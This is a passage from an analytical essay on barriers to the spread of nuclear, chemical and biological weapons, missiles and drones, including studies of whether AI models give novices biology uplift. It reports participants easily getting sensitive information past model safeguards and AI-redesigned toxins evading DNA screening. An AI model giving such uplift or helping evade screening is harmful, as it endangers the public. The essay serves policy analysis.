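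The plans Khan had taken from the Netherlands gave Pakistan itself no obvious head start. They were for a machine that Urenco, the European enrichment company, had already abandoned. They were incomplete and partly wrong, and they came without the people who knew why the designers had made their choices. Pakistan dropped the simpler centrifuge it had been planning in favour of Khan's, and then had to change the rest of its enrichment plans to fit. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan's design took six years to complete. Simpler designs that countries developed for themselves took two years on average.

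Khan's foreign customers were worse off. They got used and broken parts for a weak machine, and Khan said that the Iranians and Libyans lacked the infrastructure, trained staff and know-how. Iran recognised that the design was poor, but it didn't test a centrifuge based on a new design until 2009. Libya never had a working plant. Khan also offered his goods to Iraq, but according to Wood and colleagues, Iraq turned him down because it suspected a sting.

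The network also made its customers easier to catch. They all needed the same parts, so an order for those parts became a warning sign. American and British intelligence knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya. In 2003 they followed a shipment of parts from the factory to a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, and had the ship intercepted. Libya gave up its programme, and the investigation exposed much of what Khan's other customers were doing. Montgomery adds that detailed knowledge of the centrifuges helped whoever built the Stuxnet worm to sabotage the ones in Iran. He concludes that the spread of centrifuges turned out to be a success for non-proliferation.

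That goes too far. Pakistan did get its bomb, and the comparison between six years and two isn't a fair test, because the two-year average comes from countries that succeeded on their own and Pakistan might have been slower than them with any design. Without Khan, Iran and Libya might have had no centrifuges for a long time. North Korea did most things right. It chose the better of Pakistan's two designs and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. Montgomery points out that North Korea's first test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan didn't bring that test forward. But Montgomery accepts that enrichment has enlarged the country's stockpile.

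The Khan case also weakens Kemp's argument less than it first seems to. Khan's customers struggled with a demanding machine and got caught buying foreign parts for it. Kemp worries about a patient government that develops a simple machine from things its own industry makes, which would leave few foreign orders to trace.

Governments in a hurry have so far preferred to buy nuclear technology rather than develop it themselves. Montgomery cites a count of at least fourteen transfers of sensitive nuclear technology between 1958 and 2002, and thinks the buyers lacked confidence in their own industry. The next government may not make the same mistake, since the history of the Khan network is now public.

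### Skill and management

Khan's plans were of limited use partly because they left out tacit knowledge. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that plans for nuclear weapons generally have this limitation. They interviewed American weapon designers and studied how other countries later built their first bombs. Designers relied heavily on judgement acquired on the job, and countries with information from an earlier programme still had to work out a lot for themselves.

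MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if all the designers retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would to some extent have been "uninvented", and anyone who wanted them back would have to do some inventing, not just copying. They rightly called this a qualified claim, because nobody could forget that a bomb is possible, and the Nth Country physicists made substantial progress on paper without a designer to teach them.

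Tacit knowledge is probably a weaker barrier for a simple centrifuge than for a warhead. Much of the skill needed to build a simple centrifuge is general engineering skill, which far more countries have now than in 1960. So Kemp can be right about centrifuges even if MacKenzie and Spinardi are right about weapons.

Nuclear weapons programmes need competent managers as well as good engineers. The political scientist Jacques Hymans found in *Botching the Bomb* (2012) that programmes had become slower and less successful even as technology improved. Of ten serious weapons projects that began after 1970, only three had produced a bomb. Successful projects that began before 1970 took about seven years on average, and the three later ones took about 17.

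Hymans blames poor management by rulers of states with weak institutions, who tend to bully their scientists, set impossible deadlines and reward loyalty over competence. He argues that this ruins projects that depend on professional pride and honest reporting. In *Unclear Physics* (2016), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer similarly concludes that Iraq's leaders could not supervise their scientists properly and that the Libyan state barely had the institutions to run a large technical project. Kemp agrees that a state has to know how to run a research programme, and names Libya and possibly Iraq as countries that didn't.

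It is hard to say how much of the slowdown was due to bad management, because export controls, inspections and American pressure all became stronger in the same period, and the later projects were mostly in poorer countries. These causes also reinforce one another, since a badly run programme will find it harder to work around a missing part. But bad management is hard to rely on as a barrier, because other governments can't impose it and a dictatorship can still run a nuclear programme well, as North Korea has shown.

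### Laser enrichment

Lasers could make enrichment plants even smaller. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 absorb slightly different wavelengths of light, so a precisely tuned laser can act on only the molecules that contain uranium-235. People have been trying to enrich uranium this way on an industrial scale since the 1970s. According to Acton, the United States spent 27 years and more than $2 billion on one laser process before abandoning it in 1999.

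Another process, developed by the Australian company Silex, has got further. In September 2025 its American licensee, Global Laser Enrichment, announced that it had completed a large-scale demonstration. CSIS's *SILEX* describes this as the point at which the technology became nearly commercial. On 1 December 2026, World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* reported that the US regulator had approved the company's plant at Paducah, Kentucky. The plant would extract usable uranium from the waste of older enrichment plants, and could enrich uranium to at most 8%. The company hasn't yet made a final decision to invest. The regulator licensed a similar plant in 2012, but nobody built it.

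The United States has a strong commercial reason to go ahead with laser enrichment this time. NTI's *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment* reports that American power stations use about 13 million SWU a year and that domestic plants supply only 4.8 million.

In 2012 the US government barely considered whether the technology was worth the proliferation risk. According to Acton, the regulator considered only whether the company would protect classified information and left everything else to the executive branch, which ignored the issue. The only assessment by anyone who knew the process in detail was the company's own, which was reportedly seven pages long, including three pages of author biographies.

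Acton doesn't think it was obvious whether the United States should grant a licence. A successful plant might inspire other countries to develop their own lasers, and a smaller plant that used less energy would presumably be harder to find. But if the United States had refused, the technology might have gone elsewhere.

Laser enrichment probably adds little to the danger for now. Centrifuge plants are already small enough to hide, and a simple centrifuge is much easier to build than a laser process that a $2 billion American programme failed to master. More countries can enrich uranium with lasers in a laboratory. In 2000, South Korean scientists enriched about a fifth of a gram this way without telling the IAEA. But a bomb needs kilograms, and scaling up has taken industry fifty years. If the Paducah plant makes money, other countries will at least know that laser enrichment can work on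 an industrial scale.

### Printed parts and artificial intelligence

3D printing has inspired more dramatic warnings. Montgomery quotes a 2015 newspaper headline saying that people could print guns at home and that nuclear weapons would be next. A 3D printer builds an object in thin layers from a digital file, so in principle a country could download the file for a part that no one would sell it and print the part itself.

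In practice, printing is slow, large parts are difficult to make, and a lot of skilled work is needed before and after the machine runs. Engineers also know less about how printed metal behaves under stress. Some of the special metal powders are already subject to export controls, and Montgomery argues that orders for them would reveal a programme, much as orders for aluminium tubes did in the past. He reports no evidence that printing has increased the risk from weapons of mass destruction, though the study he cites is from 2017 and printers have improved since. A printer can't make fissile material, but it might help someone build the machines that do.

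Artificial intelligence could help both those hiding a nuclear programme and those looking for one. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, call this an arms race for "(in)visibility". They are particularly concerned that AI can replace expert knowledge. Khan's customers had plans but nobody to explain them, and an AI model that could answer an engineer's questions might have saved them years.

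Allison and Herzog built a mathematical model that uses an index to track the balance between technologies that help proliferators and those that help detection. In the model, AI makes the proliferators' side grow along a logistic curve, which rises slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off. Detection improves in steps. In their simulations, it became less and less certain whether anyone would detect a secret programme. They conclude that detection may not be enough and that governments may also need to control the technologies that help proliferators.

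The model is useful for showing what would follow if detection lagged behind, but it can't show that detection will lag, because the lag is close to being an assumption of the model. Inspectors and intelligence agencies can use AI too, and if their tools improved as smoothly as the proliferators' tools, the simulation results would presumably be much less worrying.

Montgomery is more optimistic about detection. Cheap satellite images have let people outside government identify North Korean launch sites and find new Chinese missile fields in the Gobi desert. Software can flag anything odd in such images for a person to check. He also credits heat detection with the probable discovery of a secret North Korean enrichment plant at Kangson, which suggests that Wood and colleagues were too pessimistic about finding centrifuges by their heat, at least for a large plant.

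AI had a mixed record in the early trials he describes. One system that searched news articles for signs of weapons work missed cases that experts already knew about. That trial dates from 2021, so it is very weak evidence of what current models could do. Governments also learn from satellite images what kinds of building attract attention, and fake images could help hide a real programme.

There seems to be no public case yet of AI making a decisive difference to either side. Montgomery expects each new route to a bomb to keep provoking tighter controls, as happened after the discoveries in Iraq and again after the Khan network. But each time the controls came after the discovery, and this pattern gives no protection against a country that nobody catches in time.

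### Why small groups are still stuck

The barrier has fallen a long way for states. Perhaps a few dozen that lack the bomb could now build one within several years if they were determined and reasonably well run. The change has mattered much less for terrorists and other small groups.

Money isn't the only barrier. Some groups could have raised the $20 million in Kemp's estimate. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult of the 1990s, had far more than that, as well as members with scientific training. It bought a remote sheep station in Western Australia in 1993, hoping to mine uranium there, and its members asked about buying a warhead in Russia, but both efforts failed.

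A group that wanted to enrich uranium itself would need several tonnes of natural uranium, a chemical plant to turn it into gas, dozens of skilled people and years without interruption. A government can set this up on its own territory, give a civil reason for it and keep the police away, but a terrorist group has to do it in a country where the police are looking for the group. Even a centrifuge plant that satellites can't find would have neighbours, suppliers and employees who might report it.

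No terrorist group is known to have built a centrifuge plant, more than twenty years after experts warned that the centrifuge might put nuclear weapons into the hands of terrorists. *Slender and Elegant, It Fuels the Bomb*, a March 2004 New York Times article republished by Electricity Forum, reported those warnings.

### Stealing the material

A group that can't make fissile material could try to steal it. The world has well over a thousand tonnes of highly enriched uranium, mostly in military hands, and a bomb needs about 25 kg, less than one part in 40,000 of that stock. Theft would bypass both the physical and the industrial barrier, so preventing it depends on guards, locks and accounting.

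The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argued in the 2000s that every store of weapon-usable material should have the same protection as a nuclear weapon, because terrorists will go wherever access is easiest. At the time, international standards were voluntary, and many countries didn't meet them. A treaty amendment that took effect in 2016 made some protection compulsory for the countries that accept it. But each country still guards its own material, and outsiders can see little of how well it is guarded.

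Thieves have stolen small amounts of nuclear material, mostly in the years after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1994 German police seized 363 grams of plutonium at Munich airport, and Czech police found 2.7 kg of highly enriched uranium in a car in Prague. The Prague uranium, one of the largest known seizures, was about a tenth of the IAEA's significant quantity. Most later seizures have involved only grams. These small amounts are only partly reassuring, because the owners had seldom noticed that anything was missing, which makes it hard to know how much the police never found.

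Security has also failed at sites that should have been well protected. In 2007 two armed teams broke into South Africa's Pelindaba site, which held hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium left over from the country's weapons programme. They reached a control room and shot a worker before fleeing, and nobody has publicly established who they were or what they wanted. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other peace activists cut through the fences at Y-12 in Oak Ridge and reached the outside wall of the building that stores much of America's weapons uranium.

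In the early 1990s, more than 50 countries had at least a kilogram of weapon-usable nuclear material. By 2023 only 22 did, because the others had sent theirs away or converted it to a less dangerous form, often with American help. This is probably the most useful thing anyone has done about nuclear terrorism, since a country without such material has none to guard.

### Forecasts of nuclear terrorism

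Al-Qaeda's leaders called getting weapons of mass destruction a "religious duty", according to Sierra Club's *Dangerous Liaisons*. In the early 1990s the group tried to buy uranium in Sudan, but the sellers seem to have cheated it. In August 2001 Osama bin Laden met two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists in Afghanistan.

After the attacks of September 2001, many experts expected worse attacks. In his 2004 book *Nuclear Terrorism*, the political scientist Graham Allison judged that a nuclear terrorist attack on America was more likely than not within ten years if policy didn't change. In 2005 Senator Richard Lugar asked roughly eighty security experts to estimate the chance of a nuclear attack anywhere in the world over the next decade. Their average answer was 29%, and most thought terrorists were more likely than a government to carry out such an attack.

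John Mueller, the best-known sceptic, argued in *Atomic Obsession* (2010) that terrorists would have to clear about twenty hurdles, from finding a corrupt insider to getting the finished bomb to its target. If they had an even chance at each, they would clear them all about once in a million attempts:

0.5^20 ≈ 1 / 1,000,000

This makes nuclear terrorism look more unlikely than it is. Multiplying the chances assumes that the steps are independent, or at least that 50% is still the right figure for a group that has cleared all the earlier ones. A group good enough to steal 25 kg of uranium and keep it secret would probably have a better than 50% chance at many of the later steps. It could also try again after some failures. Mueller is right that a plot has many chances to fail, but how many depends almost entirely on how finely one divides the plot.

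No nuclear terrorist attack has occurred, but this is only modest evidence against the gloomier forecasts. If the chance of an attack had been 29% in each of the two decades after Lugar's survey, the chance of no attack in either would have been 0.71 × 0.71, or about 50%. At 50% a decade, it would have been 25%. Graham Allison's forecast was also conditional, and governments spent a good deal on securing material after he made it. The stronger evidence for a low risk is that no group is known to have come close. Police have never found one with enough material for a bomb, or even a large part of it.

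Cheaper enrichment could also help terrorists who never build a centrifuge, because the risk of theft depends partly on how many states have nuclear material to steal. If centrifuges let ten more countries make highly enriched uranium, each would have a stock to guard and employees who could be bribed or threatened, and some of those governments might fall.

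## Did similar barriers hold for chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles?

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, the computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) warned that individuals and small groups would soon be able to cause destruction that had once required a state. He accepted that nuclear weapons had needed rare materials and protected information, and that chemical and biological weapons had usually needed large-scale work. But he thought that dangerous uses of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics "will not require large facilities or rare raw materials", only knowledge. He also thought that some of these inventions, unlike bombs, could copy themselves.

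Nobody has yet caused mass destruction in the way Joy feared. Chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles are a test of his reasoning, because they have existed for decades and none of them needs anything as scarce as fissile material. If scarce materials were the only barrier, these weapons would be everywhere by now. Small drones are nearly everywhere, but the rest have spread much less.

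### Chemical weapons

No single ingredient is essential to chemical weapons. Many substances are poisonous enough, and industry needs many of them. Phosgene, which caused most of the gas deaths in the First World War, is now a raw material for plastics, and factories make millions of tonnes of it a year.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 members, therefore bans a purpose. Members may not make or keep any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it appears on a list. The convention also has three lists, called schedules, which tell inspectors where to look:

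- Schedule 1 covers agents such as the nerve gas sarin and their closest ingredients, which have almost no civil use. A country may hold at most one tonne of them in total, for purposes such as testing gas masks.
- Schedule 2 covers riskier chemicals that industry uses in modest amounts.
- Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene.

Companies that handle more than a set amount of certain chemicals must declare them to their governments, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit roughly 240 industrial sites in a normal year. The inspectors can't track chemicals by quantity the way the IAEA tracks plutonium, because the amounts are too large. A plant that makes 100,000 tonnes of phosgene a year and measures it to within 0.1% could still be off by 100 tonnes. Inspectors mostly check that a plant's equipment and records fit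 the business it claims to be in.

The lists can also be out of date. Members added the Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1 only after attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018.

Even so, by July 2023 the convention's members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes in all. Syria is the convention's worst failure. It joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin again in 2017.

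Governments probably found chemical weapons easier to give up than nuclear ones because they were less useful. Troops with masks and suits can survive a gas attack, and the wind can blow the gas back onto the attackers. Weak demand may explain as much of the Chemical Weapons Convention's success as inspections do.

### What Aum Shinrikyo managed to do

The convention binds governments, but a cult or terrorist group can ignore it. The best evidence of what such a group can do comes from Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that also looked for uranium in Australia. Olson's *Aum Shinrikyo* (1999) reports that one of the cult's leaders estimated its wealth in March 1995 at about $1.5 billion, and puts its worldwide membership at 20,000 to 40,000. The cult owned a computer business and a chain of restaurants, and it was good at recruiting scientists and engineers, though most were young and inexperienced.

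The Aum Shinrikyo cult built a sarin factory at its base near Mount Fuji with first-rate equipment bought openly. Its engineers planned to make thousands of kilograms a year, but an accident in the summer of 1994 shut the plant. The cult then tried and failed to recruit Russian chemical-weapons engineers to restart it.

The cult still had enough sarin for two major attacks. In June 1994 members released it in the city of Matsumoto, near a dormitory housing three judges who were hearing a case against the cult. In March 1995, knowing a police raid was coming, they released more on five trains in the Tokyo subway. *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, a page from Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency, lists 8 dead in Matsumoto and 13 in Tokyo, with more than 5,800 injured in the subway. A fourteenth Tokyo victim died in 2020, according to ABC News' *30 years after deadly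 Tokyo subway gassing*.

Aum Shinrikyo showed that a non-state group can make a nerve agent, and Islamic State later made mustard gas and used it in Iraq and Syria. But Aum had over a billion dollars, and its nerve agent killed only 22 people. In 2004, ten ordinary bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190.

Aum's biological weapons were even less effective, and seem to have harmed nobody. The cult worked on botulinum toxin and anthrax, and *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*, a paper on a different cult, counts ten failed attempts to use them. The fullest account of why they failed is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), which draws on interviews with former insiders. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* uses that research, which he helped with at an early stage. It reports that the cult produced an estimated 450 tonnes of supposedly toxic liquid, but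 mice given the liquid stayed healthy, and a member who nearly drowned in a tank of it didn't get ill. The anthrax was a strain used for vaccines.

Bleek thinks the cult probably never had a dangerous strain of either organism, and that many of the later steps would have defeated it even if it had. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological work, had studied viruses and had little feel for bacteria. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, said that a trained chemist can follow a recipe but growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). He also described leaders who exaggerated their progress to please the cult's founder, Shoko Asahara. Hymans found much the same behaviour in badly run nuclear programmes.

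Asahara concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, concluded that biological weapons may be far harder for terrorists to make than many people had claimed. Bleek partly agrees but attributes Aum's failure about as much to the cult's bungling as to the difficulty of the task. This seems right, because a group that made so many mistakes is poor evidence of how a competent one would do.

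### Why nobody inspects for biological weapons

Biological weapons do badly on nearly all of the four tests. Most of the organisms exist in nature, a small laboratory can hold them, and living things copy themselves. A bacterium that divides every half hour divides 48 times in a day. With unlimited food and space, its descendants would number:

2^48 ≈ 280 trillion

A speck of a pathogen can grow into a large amount before it runs out of food and space. The IAEA's method of counting nuclear material would therefore be useless for pathogens, since someone could steal a trace too small to notice, or report every gram correctly and grow more the next day.

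The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and possession of biological weapons but has no inspectors. Members may still work with dangerous organisms for peaceful and protective purposes, such as making vaccines. Weapons work often uses the same equipment, so an inspector would have to judge what the scientists intended. Members negotiated an inspection system from 1995 to 2001, but the United States then rejected the draft, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories.

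The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention, signed it, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff, partly under the cover of a civilian drug organisation. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which the government blamed on bad meat. Western governments learned how big the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

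### Skill as the main obstacle

Given all this, it's surprising that biological weapons haven't spread widely. The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives the most detailed explanation in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She interviewed scientists from the former Soviet and American programmes and compared those programmes with Iraq's, South Africa's and Aum's. She concluded that the scientists needed tacit knowledge and an organisation in which people with different skills could work together for years, and that materials and written instructions were seldom the main problem.

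Living organisms vary, which makes biological weapons harder to produce. A process that works in one laboratory can fail in another for reasons nobody wrote down. When the Soviet Union moved anthrax production to a new plant in Kazakhstan, the plant needed experienced people from the older sites as well as the documents, and it still took years to get the process working. Secrecy also hindered the work by keeping scientists from learning from their colleagues. Iraq spent heavily but produced only crude weapons that would probably have worked badly.

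Most of these programmes concentrated on agents that don't pass from person to person, so they had to make and spread large amounts. A contagious virus would reduce that need because infected people pass it on. Biologists also now buy kits and services for tasks that used to take long practice. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's history is therefore strong evidence about last century's programmes but weaker evidence about a small team today.

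The record of attacks fits her account so far. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* lists only one successful attack with a highly dangerous pathogen, the anthrax letters posted in the United States in 2001, which killed five people. Investigators traced the letters to an American biodefence researcher, who already had the skill and material that Aum lacked. He had taken the anthrax from the laboratory where he worked.

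### Could AI supply the skill?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, fears that AI will remove this obstacle. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he takes up Joy's warning and argues that mass killing requires both ability and motive, which rarely occur together. Someone who could build a biological weapon probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose. A violent loner usually lacks the skill and discipline. But if an AI model could talk him through the work for weeks or months, much as a support line helps people fix their computers, he would gain an expert's ability.

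To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that Bostrom's one person in a million, or about 8,000 people, would want to start a plague, and that one person in 100,000 has the skill. If skill and motive are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 8,000 ÷ 100,000, or 0.08. If AI gave the skill to one person in 100, the number would be 80. Amodei thinks skilled people are less likely than others to have the motive, which would make the starting number smaller and the jump bigger.

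Sceptics used to say that all the information was already on Google, but Amodei replies that the practical know-how never was. They then said that models couldn't help with the whole process. He answers that by mid-2025 Anthropic's tests suggested its models might be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas. The objection he takes most seriously is that few killers would choose this method, because it takes months of patience, may infect the attacker, and doesn't suit the military fantasies that many killers have. Amodei considers this weak protection, since the motive has to arise only once. His reply is fair if AI really does supply the skill.

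Several groups have tested whether AI helps people with biology tasks by giving some people AI and others only the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews the early trials, by OpenAI and the research institute RAND, which found that AI helped little. Later trials on paper and on screen found that it helped much more. They include one in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, and one in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial in a real laboratory.

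| Trial | Participants | Task | Result with AI, compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts and 50 students | Written answers about biological threats | At most a mild gain, not statistically significant |
| RAND, 2024 | Teams acting as attackers | Written attack plans | No significant difference in how workable the plans were |
| UK AISI | Non-experts | Written laboratory instructions for recovering a virus | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible result |
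| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Eight sets of biology problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Eight weeks of laboratory work | 5.2% finished the core tasks, against 6.6% |

The British figure is smaller than it looks, because it compares odds, not probabilities. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for instance, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 54% of the AI group succeeded, which is still a large effect.

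Zhang and colleagues' novices also beat experts on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible. The comparison slightly favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. But the AI models often scored higher alone than the novices did using them, so the novices weren't getting as much from the models as they could have. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models, despite the safeguards.

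### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues tested whether such gains carry over to physical work. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 of them access to the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with some safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory and worked alone on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used is harmless.

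Four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at keeping human cells alive, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, though even that difference just missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

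The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect but poor evidence against a moderate one, because so few people finished that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish, so they badly underestimated how hard the work would be.

Some of the details support the idea that tacit knowledge was what the novices lacked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what a technique looks like. People with AI became somewhat less confident in it as the weeks passed, while people without it grew surer that it would have helped them. The models also made mistakes in choosing genetic sequences and materials, and novices couldn't spot them. But more than half of the internet group learned to keep cells alive,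 a skill that supposedly needs a teacher, which suggests that some tacit knowledge is easier to acquire than the rest.

The trial also made some things easier than they would be for an attacker. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and nobody had to combine the separate tasks into one project or avoid the police.

### How much has changed since then

The models in that trial are well over a year old, and the best models of December 2026 are much stronger. But in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 already outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an AI testing organisation. The novices had access to o3, and most still failed. Better answers may therefore help novices less than expected, at least until they learn what to ask.

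According to a dissenting analysis described by Chan and colleagues, the tacit-knowledge barrier is overstated, and current models can accurately guide someone through recovering live poliovirus from commercially bought DNA. Accurate guidance doesn't show that a novice would succeed, but it removes one of the problems Hong and colleagues saw. The British institute reports that novices with AI have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies, and that those who used the model more did better. Hong and colleagues found no such link. The British studies are unpublished, so it's hard to say why the results differ.

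Robots could lower the skill barrier more than better advice could. Chan and colleagues report that an OpenAI model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA correctly. Someone whose robot handles the liquids doesn't need a steady hand or years of practice. For now, such robots are expensive and need people to set them up, so they are more likely to help an organised group than someone working alone.

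The newest trial adds very little evidence. The AI company Reflection gave novices five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, using either its own Beam model or a rival, Kimi K3. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model offers material help. But the trial was small, one participant's result was an outlier, and nobody tested a plan in a laboratory. The trial also compared the two models only with each other, so it can't show how much more either one helps than the internet alone.

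All of these laboratory results concern novices, who may not be the people to worry about most. Chan and colleagues think people with some university biology could gain more from AI, because they can ask better questions and notice bad answers. Even a large gain in skill might not raise the risk of attacks proportionally. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. That estimate is a guess, but a doubled risk would still be very bad.

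### A checkpoint for DNA

Governments could respond by creating an artificial bottleneck. Someone who has no sample of a virus may try to build it from its genetic sequence. That requires DNA, which most laboratories order from specialist companies. Chan and colleagues call DNA synthesis a critical control point because it turns a computer design into a physical molecule. A company can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is.

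Many of the largest DNA synthesis companies screen orders voluntarily. In 2024 the US government told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace those rules within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that no federal rule required companies to screen orders. Britain has voluntary guidance, and the European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025.

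The existing screening of orders for genetic sequences can be evaded. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. The researchers had disguised their orders, so they were testing screening against deliberate evasion, which a terrorist would also attempt.

AI also makes DNA orders harder to screen, because screening software mostly checks for similarity to known threats and AI can design sequences that do the same job but look quite different. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists showed that redesigned toxins could get past several screening programs. The team then helped update the software, which caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. Benchtop machines that print DNA are a further problem because their owners don't have to order it from anyone.

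Screening DNA orders is still worthwhile because it is cheap and barely affects honest customers, but it is a much weaker checkpoint than uranium enrichment. Nobody can make a uranium bomb without enriched uranium, even in a country with no laws. Screening works only where companies do it, and it doesn't stop someone who gets an organism from nature or steals it from a laboratory.

### Long-range rockets

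Rockets do face a physical barrier. A rocket has to carry its own fuel, and the fuel for the last part of the flight is a load that the first part has to lift. The rocket equation gives the share of a rocket's starting mass that has to be fuel:

fuel share = 1 − e^(−v/u)

Here v is the speed the rocket must reach and u is the speed of its exhaust. This example uses an exhaust speed of 2.5 km per second and leaves out gravity and air resistance during the climb. A range of 300 km needs a speed of about 1.7 km per second, so about half of the rocket's mass is fuel. Intercontinental range needs about 7 km per second, so the share rises to 94%. The engines, tanks, guidance and warhead have to fit into the remaining 6%, which is why such rockets drop empty stages on the way up.

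In 1987, seven industrial countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement on exports that now has 35 members. Its strictest rules cover rockets and drones that can carry 500 kg for at least 300 km, roughly what it would take to deliver a simple nuclear warhead. Members are supposed to refuse nearly all exports of these systems.

The regime has had some success. Argentina gave up its Condor II missile in the early 1990s after losing foreign suppliers and coming under American pressure. This also hurt its partners, Egypt and Iraq. The need for testing also helps limit the spread of missiles, because a country can't trust a long-range missile it has never flown, and satellites and radar can detect a launch. Fewer than ten states have intercontinental missiles.

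The regime did not stop North Korea, which was outside it, from copying short-range Soviet missiles, selling its versions to Iran and others, and later building intercontinental ones. Long-range missiles have also spread beyond states. The Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, have fired ballistic missiles at Israel, nearly 2,000 km away. They depended on Iran for the technology, so in this case the barrier failed because a government chose to help them.

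### Cheap drones

Small drones face almost none of these obstacles. They need motors, batteries, cameras and control chips, which factories already make by the million for phones, toys and hobbyists. Islamic State dropped grenades from consumer drones in Mosul in 2016 and 2017. Ukrainian officials said their country made more than two million drones in 2024, many costing a few hundred dollars.

Range is no longer a reliable obstacle either. Iran's Shahed-136, which Russia also builds in large numbers, flies well over 1,000 km with a warhead of about 50 kg. It is slow and fairly easy to shoot down, but it costs far less than most of the missiles used against it. Because its payload is far below 500 kg, it falls outside the missile regime's strictest rules.

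Tighter rules on drones might not have changed much. China makes most of the world's small drones and many of their parts, and it has restricted some exports since 2023, but both sides in Ukraine have still been able to get parts. Governments also don't want to keep drones from everyone, because farmers, film crews and their own armies use them.

### What separated the cases

The four tests predict some of these outcomes much better than others.

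| | Irreplaceable input? | Costly and hard to hide? | Expensive to copy? | Do states want to restrict it? | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Costly, but now easier to hide | Yes | Mostly | Nine states |
| Chemical weapons | No | Only in large amounts | Yes | Yes | A few states; small amounts by two non-state groups |
| Biological weapons | No | No | No | Yes, but without inspections | Possibly a few states |
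| Long-range rockets | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Some states and groups they supply |
| Small drones | No | No | No | No | Almost anyone |

Nuclear weapons and small drones are at opposite ends of the range. Biological weapons look more like drones than like nuclear weapons in the first three columns, yet hardly anyone seems to have them. This is because the work takes skill that few people have, and because most governments and terrorists have found other weapons more useful.

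A shortage of skilled people and a lack of interest are both less dependable barriers than a scarce material. Governments can weigh uranium, but they have no good way to measure how many people could build a biological weapon, so they might not notice if the number rose from a few thousand to a few million. A lack of interest can end after one successful attack that others want to imitate.

Civil demand also strongly affected which barriers fell. Centrifuge parts have few civil buyers, and intercontinental rockets have no consumer market. Phone makers and hobbyists paid for the cheap cameras, batteries and chips that drones use, so weapons programmes didn't have to. In biology, drug companies and universities similarly want DNA, laboratory robots and AI models that are cheaper and easier to use, and their spending is also lowering the skill barrier for everyone else.

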